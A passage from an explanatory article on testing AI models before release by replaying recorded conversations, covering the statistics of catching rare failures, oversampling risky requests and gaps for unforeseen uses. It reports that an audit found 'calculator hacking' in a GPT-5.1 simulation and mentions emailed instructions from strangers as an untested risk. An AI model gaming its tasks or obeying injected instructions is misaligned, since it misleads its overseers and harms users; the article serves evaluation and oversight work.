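or about 10%. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. Meanwhile, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures daily. In its own experiments, OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 replays, and the audit still has to notice it.

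There is little evidence that the audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers applied it afterwards to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common and which they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, it found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. The team concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. This assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times, which the study did not test.

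Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens only when a user asks the model to manage a bank account, such requests make up 1% of conversations, and the model fails on one in 100,000 of them. A million replays of those requests would produce about ten failures, and multiplying that failure rate by 1% gives the rate for all conversations. However, the developer has to suspect beforehand that bank account requests cause the failure, and needs a million recorded examples of them.

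### Requests nobody has made yet

Reweighting can't correct for requests that never appear in the recordings. People ask a model for what they think it can do, so if the old model could work unattended for only ten minutes, its recorded conversations won't include users handing over a week's work. If it had no access to email, no recording shows what happens when a message from a stranger contains instructions. Such requests make the chi-square bound infinite, however accurate the replays are. The GPT-5 releases were a mild test of this problem, since each was a modest step from the last. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

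OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a model trained for long tasks by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

Limited use of this kind can also supply the missing recordings. For GPT-5.6 Sol's coding forecast, OpenAI replayed sessions with both GPT-5.5 and a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so some requests came from people who already knew what the new model could do. Those people all worked at OpenAI, though, and the company cautions that its staff use the models differently from the public.
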